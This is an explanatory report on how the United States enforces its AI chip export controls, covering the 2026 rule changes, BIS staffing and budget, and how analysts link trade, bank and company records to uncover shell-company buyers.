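# Intelligence support to enforcement of AI chip export controls

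## The rules on AI chip exports and the agencies that enforce them

The United States restricts exports of AI chips, the advanced processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, because the same computing power can support weapons design, espionage and cyberattacks. A seller needs a government license to send chips such as Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 to China and certain other countries and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules, issues the licenses and investigates violations. BIS is not part of the intelligence community, the 18 US agencies and offices that the Director of National Intelligence oversees. It needs to know who owns a foreign buyer, where the chips went after delivery and who is using them now, but much of this information is not in its own files. Intelligence support means that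 other agencies supply this information to BIS.

### The law behind the controls

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which empowers the Commerce Department to regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. BIS implements the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The act exempts those regulations from the advance notice and public comment required for most federal rules, so BIS can change them very quickly. BIS issued the first controls on advanced computing chips on October 7, 2022, and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

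Two entries in the regulations' list of restricted items cover most of the trade. Entry 3A090 covers chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them, such as servers. The regulations measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2023 rule put chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the most restricted class, 3A090.a, along with some less powerful chips that have high performance relative to their area. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

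Whether a sale needs a license depends on where the chip is going, who will receive it and what it is for. The regulations sort destinations into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, the seller needs a license wherever the company takes delivery. BIS introduced that requirement in November 2023 and confirmed it, after exporters asked whether it still applied, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Sellers therefore cannot go by the buyer's physical location alone, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. End-use rules can also require a license for a sale that would otherwise not need one, if the chips are for purposes such as military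 intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS warned in 2025 that giving others access to chips for training AI models could trigger these rules.

US jurisdiction also extends to goods that never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most AI chips, and many are shipped directly to customers in other countries. The advanced computing foreign direct product rule brings these chips under US law if they meet two tests, which BIS restated in its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025. The first test is, broadly, whether US technology or equipment went into making the product, and the second concerns its destination. A trader in Kuala Lumpur who resells a Taiwanese-made server to Shanghai can therefore break US law without dealing with an American. Transshipment, or sending goods through a third country, is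 legal in itself but becomes an offense when it conceals a prohibited destination. Diversion is moving a controlled item to a user or country other than the declared or authorized one.

For a year and a half, BIS did not fully use these powers. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for the most capable chips worldwide, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS still required a license for exports to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for some partners, and to companies elsewhere with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Malaysia and Singapore were outside those groups, so a buyer there that passed for a local firm could receive B200s without anyone applying to BIS for a license.

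### What changed in 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). At the time, BIS presumed it would deny license applications for such sales. On January 15, 2026, it published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and it now reviews these applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within these limits, but the B200 is not.

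The applicant must certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers, that the computing power shipped to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received in the same product, and that no military user will get the chips or remote access to them. It must also list the intended remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A US laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample from every shipment.

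This makes enforcement harder in one respect, because an H200 in a Chinese data center is no longer strong evidence of a violation. It may be there under a license, and investigators have to trace the individual unit to find out. The export route also matters, because the more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States. An H200 exported from a third country still faces a presumption of denial. No outside party checks the customer in the way the laboratory checks the chip, and the applicant relies largely on the Chinese recipient for information about remote users. BIS committed to routinely confirming relevant parts of the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but did not specify any methods.

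The next change, effective July 10, 2026, allowed the United Arab Emirates government and approved companies to receive AI chips without a license. The UAE government had lobbied for years against the caution of earlier administrations, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the eligible recipients: government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or contractors; eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries; and two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they must apply to keep it if they have not become US companies by then. BIS still enforces the license requirement for every other buyer in the country.

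Under this exemption, enforcers have to establish that chips shipped to a listed company stay with it, and that nobody else is buying in its name. They have fewer records to work from, because exporters don't file license applications for exempt sales. BIS expected the UAE changes as a whole to reduce applications by about 50 a year. The exemption depends on the final recipient and the end users, so a purchaser or middleman does not have to be on the list. The published list includes addresses to help exporters identify the approved firms, but for G42 and Core42 the address entry is only the word "reserved". BIS does have an enforcement officer stationed in the UAE, called an Export Control Officer, who can check in person.

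The broadest change came in November. BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 16, and it took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, meaning that it binds exporters while the public comments on it. The rule formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a license requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that certain reports reach BIS. (US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI, under an executive order; the chips are the same.)

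For those five countries, BIS will start receiving applications that name a recipient. It will have to detect false applications, buyers who falsely claim to have an American parent company to avoid applying, and trade that shifts to a sixth country. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and under the November rule, governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

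The same rule covers remote access, through which a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia without any chip entering China. BIS had treated such services as outside its regulations in a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new control applies to the chips. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers them needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen.

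Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s, at one data center or across several that share work as a unit. A data center that takes on such customers after receiving its chips needs a license at that point, and one already serving them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shops and social media, are exempt. The July list provides no exemption, because approval in the UAE does not override end-use rules of this type.

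A customs inspection cannot reveal a breach of this control. The chips may be where the exporter declared them, in a building that US officers have visited, because the violation depends on who logs in and how much computing they use. To find it, enforcers need to see rental contracts and usage records and know who owns each large customer. They also have to determine whether the machines are being used for a recommender system or to train a language model.

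They may also have to defend the rule in court. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* argued, when the idea was still under discussion, that the 2018 act covers the movement of commodities, software and technology, and that restricting remote use would depart from long-standing policy. The House of Representatives passed a bill on January 12, 2026 to give BIS explicit authority over remote access, the law firm Latham & Watkins reported. The November rule avoids part of the blog's objection by tying the control to shipments and transfers of chips. It is harder to defend where a data center merely changes customers and no hardware moves. Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's assertions about the legal status of existing data centers "contestable."

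The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the rule, according to the BIS release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. BIS remains responsible for enforcement.

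### Who does what

BIS has a licensing office and an enforcement office. The licensing office reviews applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, each of which makes its own recommendation. The enforcement office employs special agents with police powers and carries out end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers to confirm who has the goods and how they are used. BIS can also impose administrative penalties, and it runs the interagency process for the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license for specified goods and usually do not get one. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes these functions.

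The Justice Department's National Security Division and local US attorneys prosecute criminal cases. The FBI investigates export crimes alongside its work against foreign spies. Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, investigates smuggling and works with the customs officers who can stop a shipment at a US port. Investigators from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations often work on the same case. The intelligence agencies collect information abroad about procurement networks and the governments behind them, but they don't make arrests or grant licenses.

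What these agencies hold about a buyer differs in kind, and the differences decide what anyone can do with it.

| | Intelligence | Law-enforcement information | Regulatory data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Intercepted messages, reports from human sources | Seized documents, bank records under subpoena, witness interviews | License applications, export declarations, reports of end-use checks |
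| Purpose | To inform officials about foreign actors | To establish whether someone committed an offense, and to prove it | To decide on licenses and check compliance |
| Secrecy | Classified, to protect sources and methods | Confidential during the investigation, with special secrecy for grand juries; partly public at trial | Mostly unclassified, with legal protection for business details |
| Permitted use | Can guide licensing, listing and investigation; use in public or in court generally needs the consent of the agency that collected it | Can support charges and serve as evidence; legal limits on wider sharing | Can support licensing, screening and enforcement, and serve as evidence; publication is restricted |

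Suppose a company in Singapore is buying servers for a hidden owner in China. The export declaration lists only the Singapore company. An intercepted message might reveal the owner, and officials could use it to refuse a license, but they could not include it in a public notice. Prosecutors would look for evidence of the owner that they could show a jury, such as bank records.

GAO found that BIS kept information relevant to license applications in several classified and unclassified systems, and did not give Defense, Energy and State, the departments that review them with it, ready access to all of that information. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this.

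### When the buyer lies

A license requirement takes effect only if someone recognizes that it applies. The exporter judges this first, relying on what the buyer says about its owners, location and plans. The exporter must inquire further if it sees a red flag, such as a new company ordering millions of dollars' worth of servers. But if the buyer lies convincingly, an honest exporter concludes that no license is needed and ships. BIS then has no application to examine, only a declaration that repeats the lie. If the exporter does apply, officials from four departments may review an application that names a false end user even though all its documents are in order.

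The problem gets worse after delivery. Chips diverted to China leave from a country where the United States has no customs officers and where reexporting them may break no local law. The diversion is punishable under the US rule, but BIS has to learn that it happened, and the parties to the sale have good reason to keep quiet. The information has to come from someone else, such as a bank, a competitor, a foreign customs service, an officer who finds an empty warehouse, or an intelligence agency that was already watching the buyer in China.

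## The analysts, agents and budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security

Export Enforcement, the arm of BIS that investigates violations, is small for the amount of trade it covers. It had about 150 agents and 40 analysts in December 2024, according to its head at the time (Axelrod, 2024, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*). In 2021, the United States recorded more than 32 million exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, or about 170,000 for each agent or analyst. Most of these exports were presumably lawful, but the staff have to find the ones that were not.

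### How information moves through BIS

The agents work for the Office of Export Enforcement. They interview witnesses, search premises and take cases to federal prosecutors. The analysts work for the Office of Enforcement Analysis, where they look for suspicious buyers in trade records, bank reports and intelligence. An analyst who finds one can send the agents a new lead, add to an open case, or help prepare a proposal to put the buyer on the Entity List. Agents also pass information to the analysts, such as a seized invoice that may name other companies to look up.

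The Information Triage Unit is one of the places where BIS deals directly with the intelligence agencies. It reviews all-source information on foreign end users, which can range from company registers to intercepted messages. In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, argues that the unit's resources are scarce and that BIS makes too little use of them. Chung wrote that BIS depends on one-off intelligence products that arrive in emails, phone calls and briefing books, often after a violation has happened. BIS therefore can't assume that anyone is watching a particular buyer on its behalf between reports. Chung would place intelligence officers inside BIS to change this.

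Export Control Officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, provide first-hand observations. If an analyst doubts that a company exists at its stated address, an officer can visit. If the officer can't confirm that the company is there, that can give agents a reason to open a case.

The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations also investigate export crimes, so two agencies can pursue the same smuggler without knowing it. For example, BIS agents might search a company where the FBI has an informant. The Department of Homeland Security hosts the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which helps prevent such conflicts by checking whether agencies' cases overlap, a process investigators call deconfliction.

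Chung complains that the Center now does little besides compare open cases, although its mandate was to improve export enforcement generally. He gives no figures for its work, and he is arguing for a larger intelligence role in enforcement. But if the Center only compares open cases, it can't find a shell company that no agency has noticed, though it can find that two agencies are investigating the same company.

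Outside the Center, agents from BIS, the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and the Defense Department's criminal investigative service work with prosecutors in the Disruptive Technology Strike Force. It operates in 17 places around the country, with support from analysts at the agencies' headquarters. Axelrod said that by December 2024 the strike force had publicly charged 25 cases, involving Russia and Iran as well as China.

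### Staff and caseload

Enforcement staff has grown faster than licensing staff. Export Enforcement had 247 positions in fiscal year 2024, 76 more than in 2013, according to GAO figures in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Over the same period, Export Administration, which handles licenses, grew by one position, to 218. More than half of BIS's new positions went to an office that protects US technology supply chains from foreign adversaries and does not work on export controls.

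Export Enforcement had 299 positions by fiscal 2026, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, the July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee by Kessler (2026), the Under Secretary who runs BIS. A position is a funded post, so the number of people at work may have been different. Kessler said enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle", and more than their counterparts at similar agencies.

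The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an idea of the agency's workload. BIS investigations that year led to the convictions of 65 people and companies. The agency also completed 53 administrative cases, sent 455 warning letters, and recorded 705 detentions and 232 seizures. Its officers and agents carried out most of the 1,840 end-use checks. Indictments rose from 112 in calendar year 2024 to 162 in 2025.

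AI chips account for only part of this. The list of convictions includes people who sent guns to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a precision grinding machine to Russia, and one who filed false export papers for a ring that smuggled stolen vehicles. Axelrod had tried to focus his staff on the most dangerous goods, users and uses by writing that goal into managers' performance plans. The share of cases that fit those priorities rose from 70% to more than 85% in a year. But the priorities also covered Russian and Iranian weapons programs, so chip cases still had to compete with other priority cases for agents.

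The number of people who have left BIS is harder to establish. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a July 2026 letter that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). That figure covers the whole department, including the Census Bureau and the weather service, and Warren asked BIS for its own number. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reported "significant personnel turnover" at the agency but gave no percentage. Enforcement may have gained positions while BIS lost experienced people, but the available counts are not enough to tell.

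The number of officers abroad is also uncertain. A House bill, in the text on Congress.wiki, put it at 11 in 2025, with no officer assigned to dozens of countries. Kessler gave a figure of 25 for 2026. BIS may have sent more officers abroad, or Kessler may have counted posts not yet filled.

### Secure rooms and data systems

Even a fully staffed BIS would have trouble using some of the intelligence available to it. Much of the information that might identify a hidden buyer is classified. To read it, staff need a security clearance at the right level, a room approved for the material, and a computer on a separate classified network. An agent whose field office has no such room must travel to one, and agents cannot copy the classified information into an unclassified case file.

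Chung wrote that BIS needs more secure offices and classified workstations, and suggested that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lend it some, because new facilities could take years. Hiring adds to the demand, since every new agent or analyst who will work with intelligence needs a background investigation and then a secure place to read the material. Kessler's testimony on next year's budget covers agents, engineers and posts abroad, but does not mention secure rooms or classified networks.

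BIS staff used to compare the foreign parties in license applications with intelligence by hand, and they managed about 800 of the roughly 40,000 applications a year. In October 2024 BIS began using the Commerce Screening System, which it built with the National Security Agency, to automatically check every foreign party to an application against certain intelligence holdings. In two months the system screened more than 7,300 applications and flagged over 420 for a licensing officer to examine before a decision, Axelrod said.

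That is about one application in 17. A match is only a reason to look more closely, and Axelrod did not say how many led to a refusal. The system also works only when someone applies for a license, so in 2025 it could miss buyers in Malaysia and Singapore who did not need one. The November 2026 rule should bring many such buyers into the system, but exempt sales to the United Arab Emirates will stay outside it.

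BIS also keeps its records in more than one system. To find out whether a buyer's address has appeared before, perhaps in an old application or the report of a failed end-use check, someone has to search each system and notice the match. A House bill summarized in Congress Docket's *H.R. 4920* would require BIS to replace its main systems with a single one that can manage cases and analyze outside trade data. The bill would also require the agency to adopt commercial data and software for tracing supply chains.

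### The budget request for 2027

BIS's funding has been erratic. Congress provided $191 million for fiscal 2025, but the White House budget office withheld $20 million of it in March 2025, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Two months later the administration requested $303 million for 2026, a 59% increase. The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full amount, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Its Senate counterpart approved $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The law President Trump signed in January 2026 gave BIS $235 million.

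For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the bureau. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) listed the additions as 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and help with cases, 38 engineers and 40 Export Control Officers. The 57 would be analysts in the Office of Enforcement Analysis, according to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). The engineers would determine whether a product needed a license and testify about it in criminal trials.

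| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS funding | $191 million, before the $20 million withheld | $235 million | $450 million |
| Export Enforcement funding | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Export Enforcement positions | 247 (fiscal 2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Officers abroad | 11 | 25 | 65 |

The enforcement figures for 2026 and 2027 are Kessler's. An earlier summary, Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), put the enforcement share of the request at about $255 million. The new agents, analysts and officers abroad add up to 387, but Kessler's figures imply growth of 370, so some of the officers are probably also counted among the 290 agents. On either count, enforcement would more than double in a single year.

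The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill, which gives BIS the full $450 million, by 32 votes to 28 on May 13 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee did not release its draft until November 12. That draft provides $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026). The two committees were $35.8 million apart, compared with $92 million the year before. If the final figure again falls between theirs, BIS will get at least $179 million more than in 2026.

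Neither bill had become law when the Senate draft came out. In August the Senate had voted 90 to 6 for a stopgap to fund the government into December (CBS News, *Senate approves bill to fund government into December*, 2026). A stopgap normally holds an agency to the previous year's rate of spending unless Congress makes an exception. BIS can't hire hundreds of agents on that budget, and each month of delay leaves less of the fiscal year to recruit and train them.

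### Whether BIS needs more agents or more licensing staff

The government's case for a larger budget begins with the workload. Kessler told the House committee that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Gregory Dunlap, a former head of BIS's Los Angeles field office, expected more money to help the bureau investigate more exporters faster, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). In a letter to the leaders of both appropriations committees, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to provide the increase (ARI, 2026).

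Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Sheppard Mullin quotes him as saying that agents bring in between three and ten times their cost each year. David Peters, the current head of Export Enforcement, said the unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Its cases that year produced $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, which is about 3.2 times the cost.

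But a few large companies paid much of that money. Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, paid $95 million, 88% of the year's administrative penalties. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, a $252 million penalty on the equipment maker Applied Materials made up nearly all of the $258 million in civil penalties that Sheppard Mullin counted. Unlike these established businesses, a shell company that forwards one consignment of servers and then closes may have no money left to collect. Agents who concentrate on shell companies could therefore do a great deal to enforce the chip controls and still bring in less than Lutnick predicts.

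GAO reported in 2025 that BIS had not documented, in its annual requests to Congress, how it arrived at the number of positions it wanted. Kessler's account of the backlog is a good reason to hire more agents, but it does not explain why the right number is 290. If BIS mostly hears about diversion late and by chance, as Chung argues, extra agents will still lack leads on the best-hidden buyers. Kessler's and Chung's accounts may both be accurate, and the 57 analysts in the request come closest to addressing Chung's concern.

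Sheppard Mullin, a law firm that advises exporters and so has an interest in faster approvals, objects that the request does nothing about the licensing backlog. About $179 million of the $215 million increase would go to Export Enforcement. Export Administration would get 38 engineers, whose job Kessler described as supporting enforcement, and another 40 people for investigations that can lead to tariffs. Warren, a Democrat, makes a similar complaint, pointing out that license applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and that BIS processed 20% fewer of them than its 2019–2023 average.

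BIS answers that 62 days is well within the 90 days the law allows, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. The average was already 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown came before the recent departures. However, the average covers only processed applications. Warren cites press reports that the agency was holding some applications indefinitely, and those would not count toward the average until BIS decided them.

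The shortage also affects enforcement, because licensing officers examine the applications that the Commerce Screening System flags. If the system kept flagging applications at the rate of its first two months, officers would have to review about 2,300 of every 40,000 applications, a year's total. The November rule will add applications for chips going to five more countries. These need careful checks on who owns the buyer, and the unit whose staff decide on them gained one position in eleven years.

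*Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement while engaging less with companies. That engagement matters because exporters deal with foreign buyers every day and can notice a strange order before any agency does. An exporter who can't get an answer from BIS about a doubtful customer may turn down the sale and never report it, leaving the buyer free to try another supplier.

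## How information is combined to identify a shell company

A shell company can look ordinary to each organization that deals with it. The seller has an order from a firm in Malaysia, a bank has a payment from Hong Kong, and a customs service has an entry for crates going to a warehouse. Each record is common in honest trade. An analyst becomes suspicious after comparing the three records and finding that the firm, the payer and the warehouse have no evident business relationship.

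The Russian and Chinese militaries could sometimes set up a shell company within days, but exposing it could take years, according to former officials interviewed for *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS published the report soon after the October 2022 chip controls, so its description of BIS's tools is partly out of date.

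*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes the details that would lead directly to enforcement: the exporter's business identity, the legal identities of the people involved, and the chips' serial numbers. Different parties usually hold these details.

### Trade records and company registers

A license application is the most detailed record BIS receives before a sale. It names the purchaser, any intermediaries, the end user, the goods and their intended use, and licensing officers can ask for more information before they decide. But it contains only what the applicant knows or chooses to say, and BIS gets one only if someone thinks the sale needs a license. An approved license doesn't show that the goods were shipped. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said in 2025 that companies use only about half of their approved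 licenses (Export Compliance Daily, *Former Official*).

Analysts learn about the shipment itself from electronic export filings, which exporters or their forwarders submit for most commercial shipments above a low value. Each filing lists the sender, the recipient abroad, the goods and their value. Customs and Border Protection and the Census Bureau run the system. A search might turn up a Malaysian firm that bought no servers for years and then bought $40 million worth in a month. The filings don't include the servers' serial numbers or identify who paid for them.

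The filings also track goods only to the first foreign destination. CSIS called the lack of data on reexports a major gap, and Borman said BIS still did not have complete information on goods leaving third countries. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur has no US export filing.

Foreign customs records can fill part of this gap. Malaysia's customs service, for example, records both imports and exports. BIS can ask a friendly government for such records, and data companies sell shipping records from countries that release them. If a firm imports 300 servers, and a week later a forwarder at the same address exports 300 boxes of "computer parts" to Hong Kong, an analyst would want to look at both companies. The records are weak evidence of what the boxes contained, though, because international tariff codes do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and a smuggler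 can misdescribe the cargo.

Company registers list directors, shareholders, an official address and a date of incorporation. Many registrars accept this information without checking it, and a hired director may appear instead of the person in charge. Some filings are in Chinese, and BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on staff in May 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist.

When CSIS did its interviews, the government's main trade database held tens of billions of records, but parts of it crashed so often that the same search, run twice, could return different results. An analyst who found no match therefore could not be sure that there was none. BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel, and one interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analyzing it. Borman said BIS had made a "significant step up" in data analytics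 during the Biden administration but still needed much more.

### What banks can see

Smugglers can falsify the name on a shipment more easily than they can hide who paid for it. US banks and other financial institutions must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction involves crime, including export control evasion.

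In *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), FinCEN and BIS asked banks to mark reports about export evasion with the term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT". The label lets analysts find these reports without searching through those about fraud, drug money and other subjects. The notice covers many kinds of goods, including AI chips and graphics processors, which banks should watch for in descriptions of what a customer is buying. Banks must keep the supporting documents for five years and provide them to FinCEN or law enforcement on request.

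Some of the notice's warning signs concern the payment. A customer may pay far more than the market price, or switch a payment at the last minute from a country of concern to a different country or company. Others concern the parties, such as a buyer that won't disclose its owners, or a mail center named as the final recipient. FinCEN and BIS caution that no single sign necessarily indicates illicit activity.

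How much a bank can see depends on how the buyer pays. Under a letter of credit, the bank promises to pay the seller once it receives the agreed documents, so it may hold invoices and shipping papers. Banks may also have customers' end-use certificates and the messages that accompany international transfers, according to *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of an alert about export violations. With a simple wire transfer, the bank may have only the names, the amount and a line of text.

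The bank doesn't know where the goods went after delivery. If the buyer and a middleman settle through foreign banks in another currency, there may be no US institution with a duty to report. Even a useful report can come too late, because a bank generally has 30 days to file after it detects something suspicious, and the chips may have left the warehouse by then.

Chung argued that if officials connected the Treasury's financial intelligence to license reviews, it could give BIS early warnings that ordinary export checks would miss. A report of an unexplained $10 million transfer is more useful to someone who knows the recipient has just ordered servers.

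### Sellers, informants and open sources

A seller has serial numbers, emails with the customer and perhaps repair requests, which can reveal where a machine is. Sellers can report a suspicious buyer, and a company that discovers its own violation can disclose it to BIS in the hope of a lower penalty. The owner of a shell company is unlikely to disclose anything, and other companies have limited legal incentive to look for their own violations. Grunewald and Fist point out that exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but it has reportedly been reluctant to do so.

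Employees and competitors sometimes offer tips. A warehouse worker may have watched people change the labels on boxes, which no database would record. A competitor may have good information and also want to hurt a rival. The analyst has to ask how the informant knows, and look for a record that would be different if the story were false.

Intelligence agencies may be able to identify the buyer in China, the one person missing from the commercial records. But the agencies collect according to their priorities, which may not include a small reseller in Penang. Chung expects reporting on export controls to remain sporadic unless policymakers direct the agencies to produce it regularly. A report may also contain only a nickname or part of a company's name, which someone has to match to a buyer.

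Journalists and independent researchers have found a lot of evidence that chips reach China, but less about how particular chips got there. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, many with photographs. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. A listing can give an investigator a seller to look into, but it won't normally name the company that took the chips out of a permitted country. CSIS cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of 24 contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defense companies awarded for AI systems. US companies had designed nearly all the chips the researchers could identify. The contracts are good evidence of where chips end up, and an analyst has to work backward from there to trace how they arrived.

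Researchers have had more success with Russian smuggling, because investigators could examine the electronics in weapon wreckage collected by Ukrainian soldiers. Nobody is collecting servers from Chinese data centers in the same way, and people who gather information in China risk retaliation from the authorities.

Location trackers avoid some of these problems because they follow the box regardless of its paperwork. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. Trackers help only after someone has flagged a shipment as suspicious. If smugglers unpack the servers, a tracker left in the box shows only where they did so. A tracker also can't identify who is using the chips.

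### Following one buyer through the records

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield Compute, orders 150 servers with eight H200s each for delivery in Malaysia. Larkfield says its ultimate parent is in Texas. If so, the sale needs no license under the November 2026 rule, provided the exporter reports it to BIS, as Morrison Foerster explained. An analyst who receives the report wants to know whether the Texas parent is a real business.

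The analyst begins with entity resolution, or working out which records refer to the same company or person. The order, the bank's report and the forwarder's invoice may each spell Larkfield's name differently, and the company may also have a Chinese name. If the records include a company registration number, it can show whether they refer to the same company. Otherwise, the analyst compares addresses, phone numbers, email accounts and directors. In an example from CSIS, software finds that a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe shares a phone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military. Such software can also match records despite a misspelled street or a birth date with the day and month reversed.

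Some matches are much stronger evidence than others. Two companies that share a director and a direct phone number are probably connected, but two that share a street address may simply have hired the same registration agent, whose office can be the legal address of hundreds of unrelated firms. If the analyst wrongly merges Larkfield with another company, that company's history is added to Larkfield's record, and every later conclusion may be wrong. Failing to connect two spellings of one name makes a large buyer look like two small ones. Recording the source of each match helps a colleague check it and undo it if necessary.

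Next, analysts link Larkfield to other parties. They can arrange the information in a knowledge graph, a database in which each company, person, address and bank account is a point and each relationship is a line. In this example, the Texas register shows that the parent is three months old and has one director. A bank report shows that the money for the servers came from a trading company in Hong Kong. That company shares a director with the forwarder who will receive the crates in Malaysia.

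No single record connected the supposed Texas business to the forwarder. Tracing the payment to the trading company and its director revealed the link. Prosecutors alleged similar mismatches in a real case, in which they charged two Chinese nationals with illegally exporting AI chips through their California company, ALX Solutions. The complaint describes freight forwarders listed as the final recipients and payments from companies not listed as receiving any goods, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

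If Larkfield's parent has its headquarters in China, Larkfield would need a license wherever it takes delivery. If its owner is on the Entity List but has its headquarters elsewhere, the shared ownership is a warning sign, but the list's restrictions do not currently apply to Larkfield unless BIS lists it by name. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that would automatically extend the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027.

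The analyst also compares the order with what Larkfield could plausibly use. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 150 such servers need about 1.5 megawatts, plus power for cooling. If Larkfield's only site is a floor of an ordinary office building, it probably can't run the servers there.

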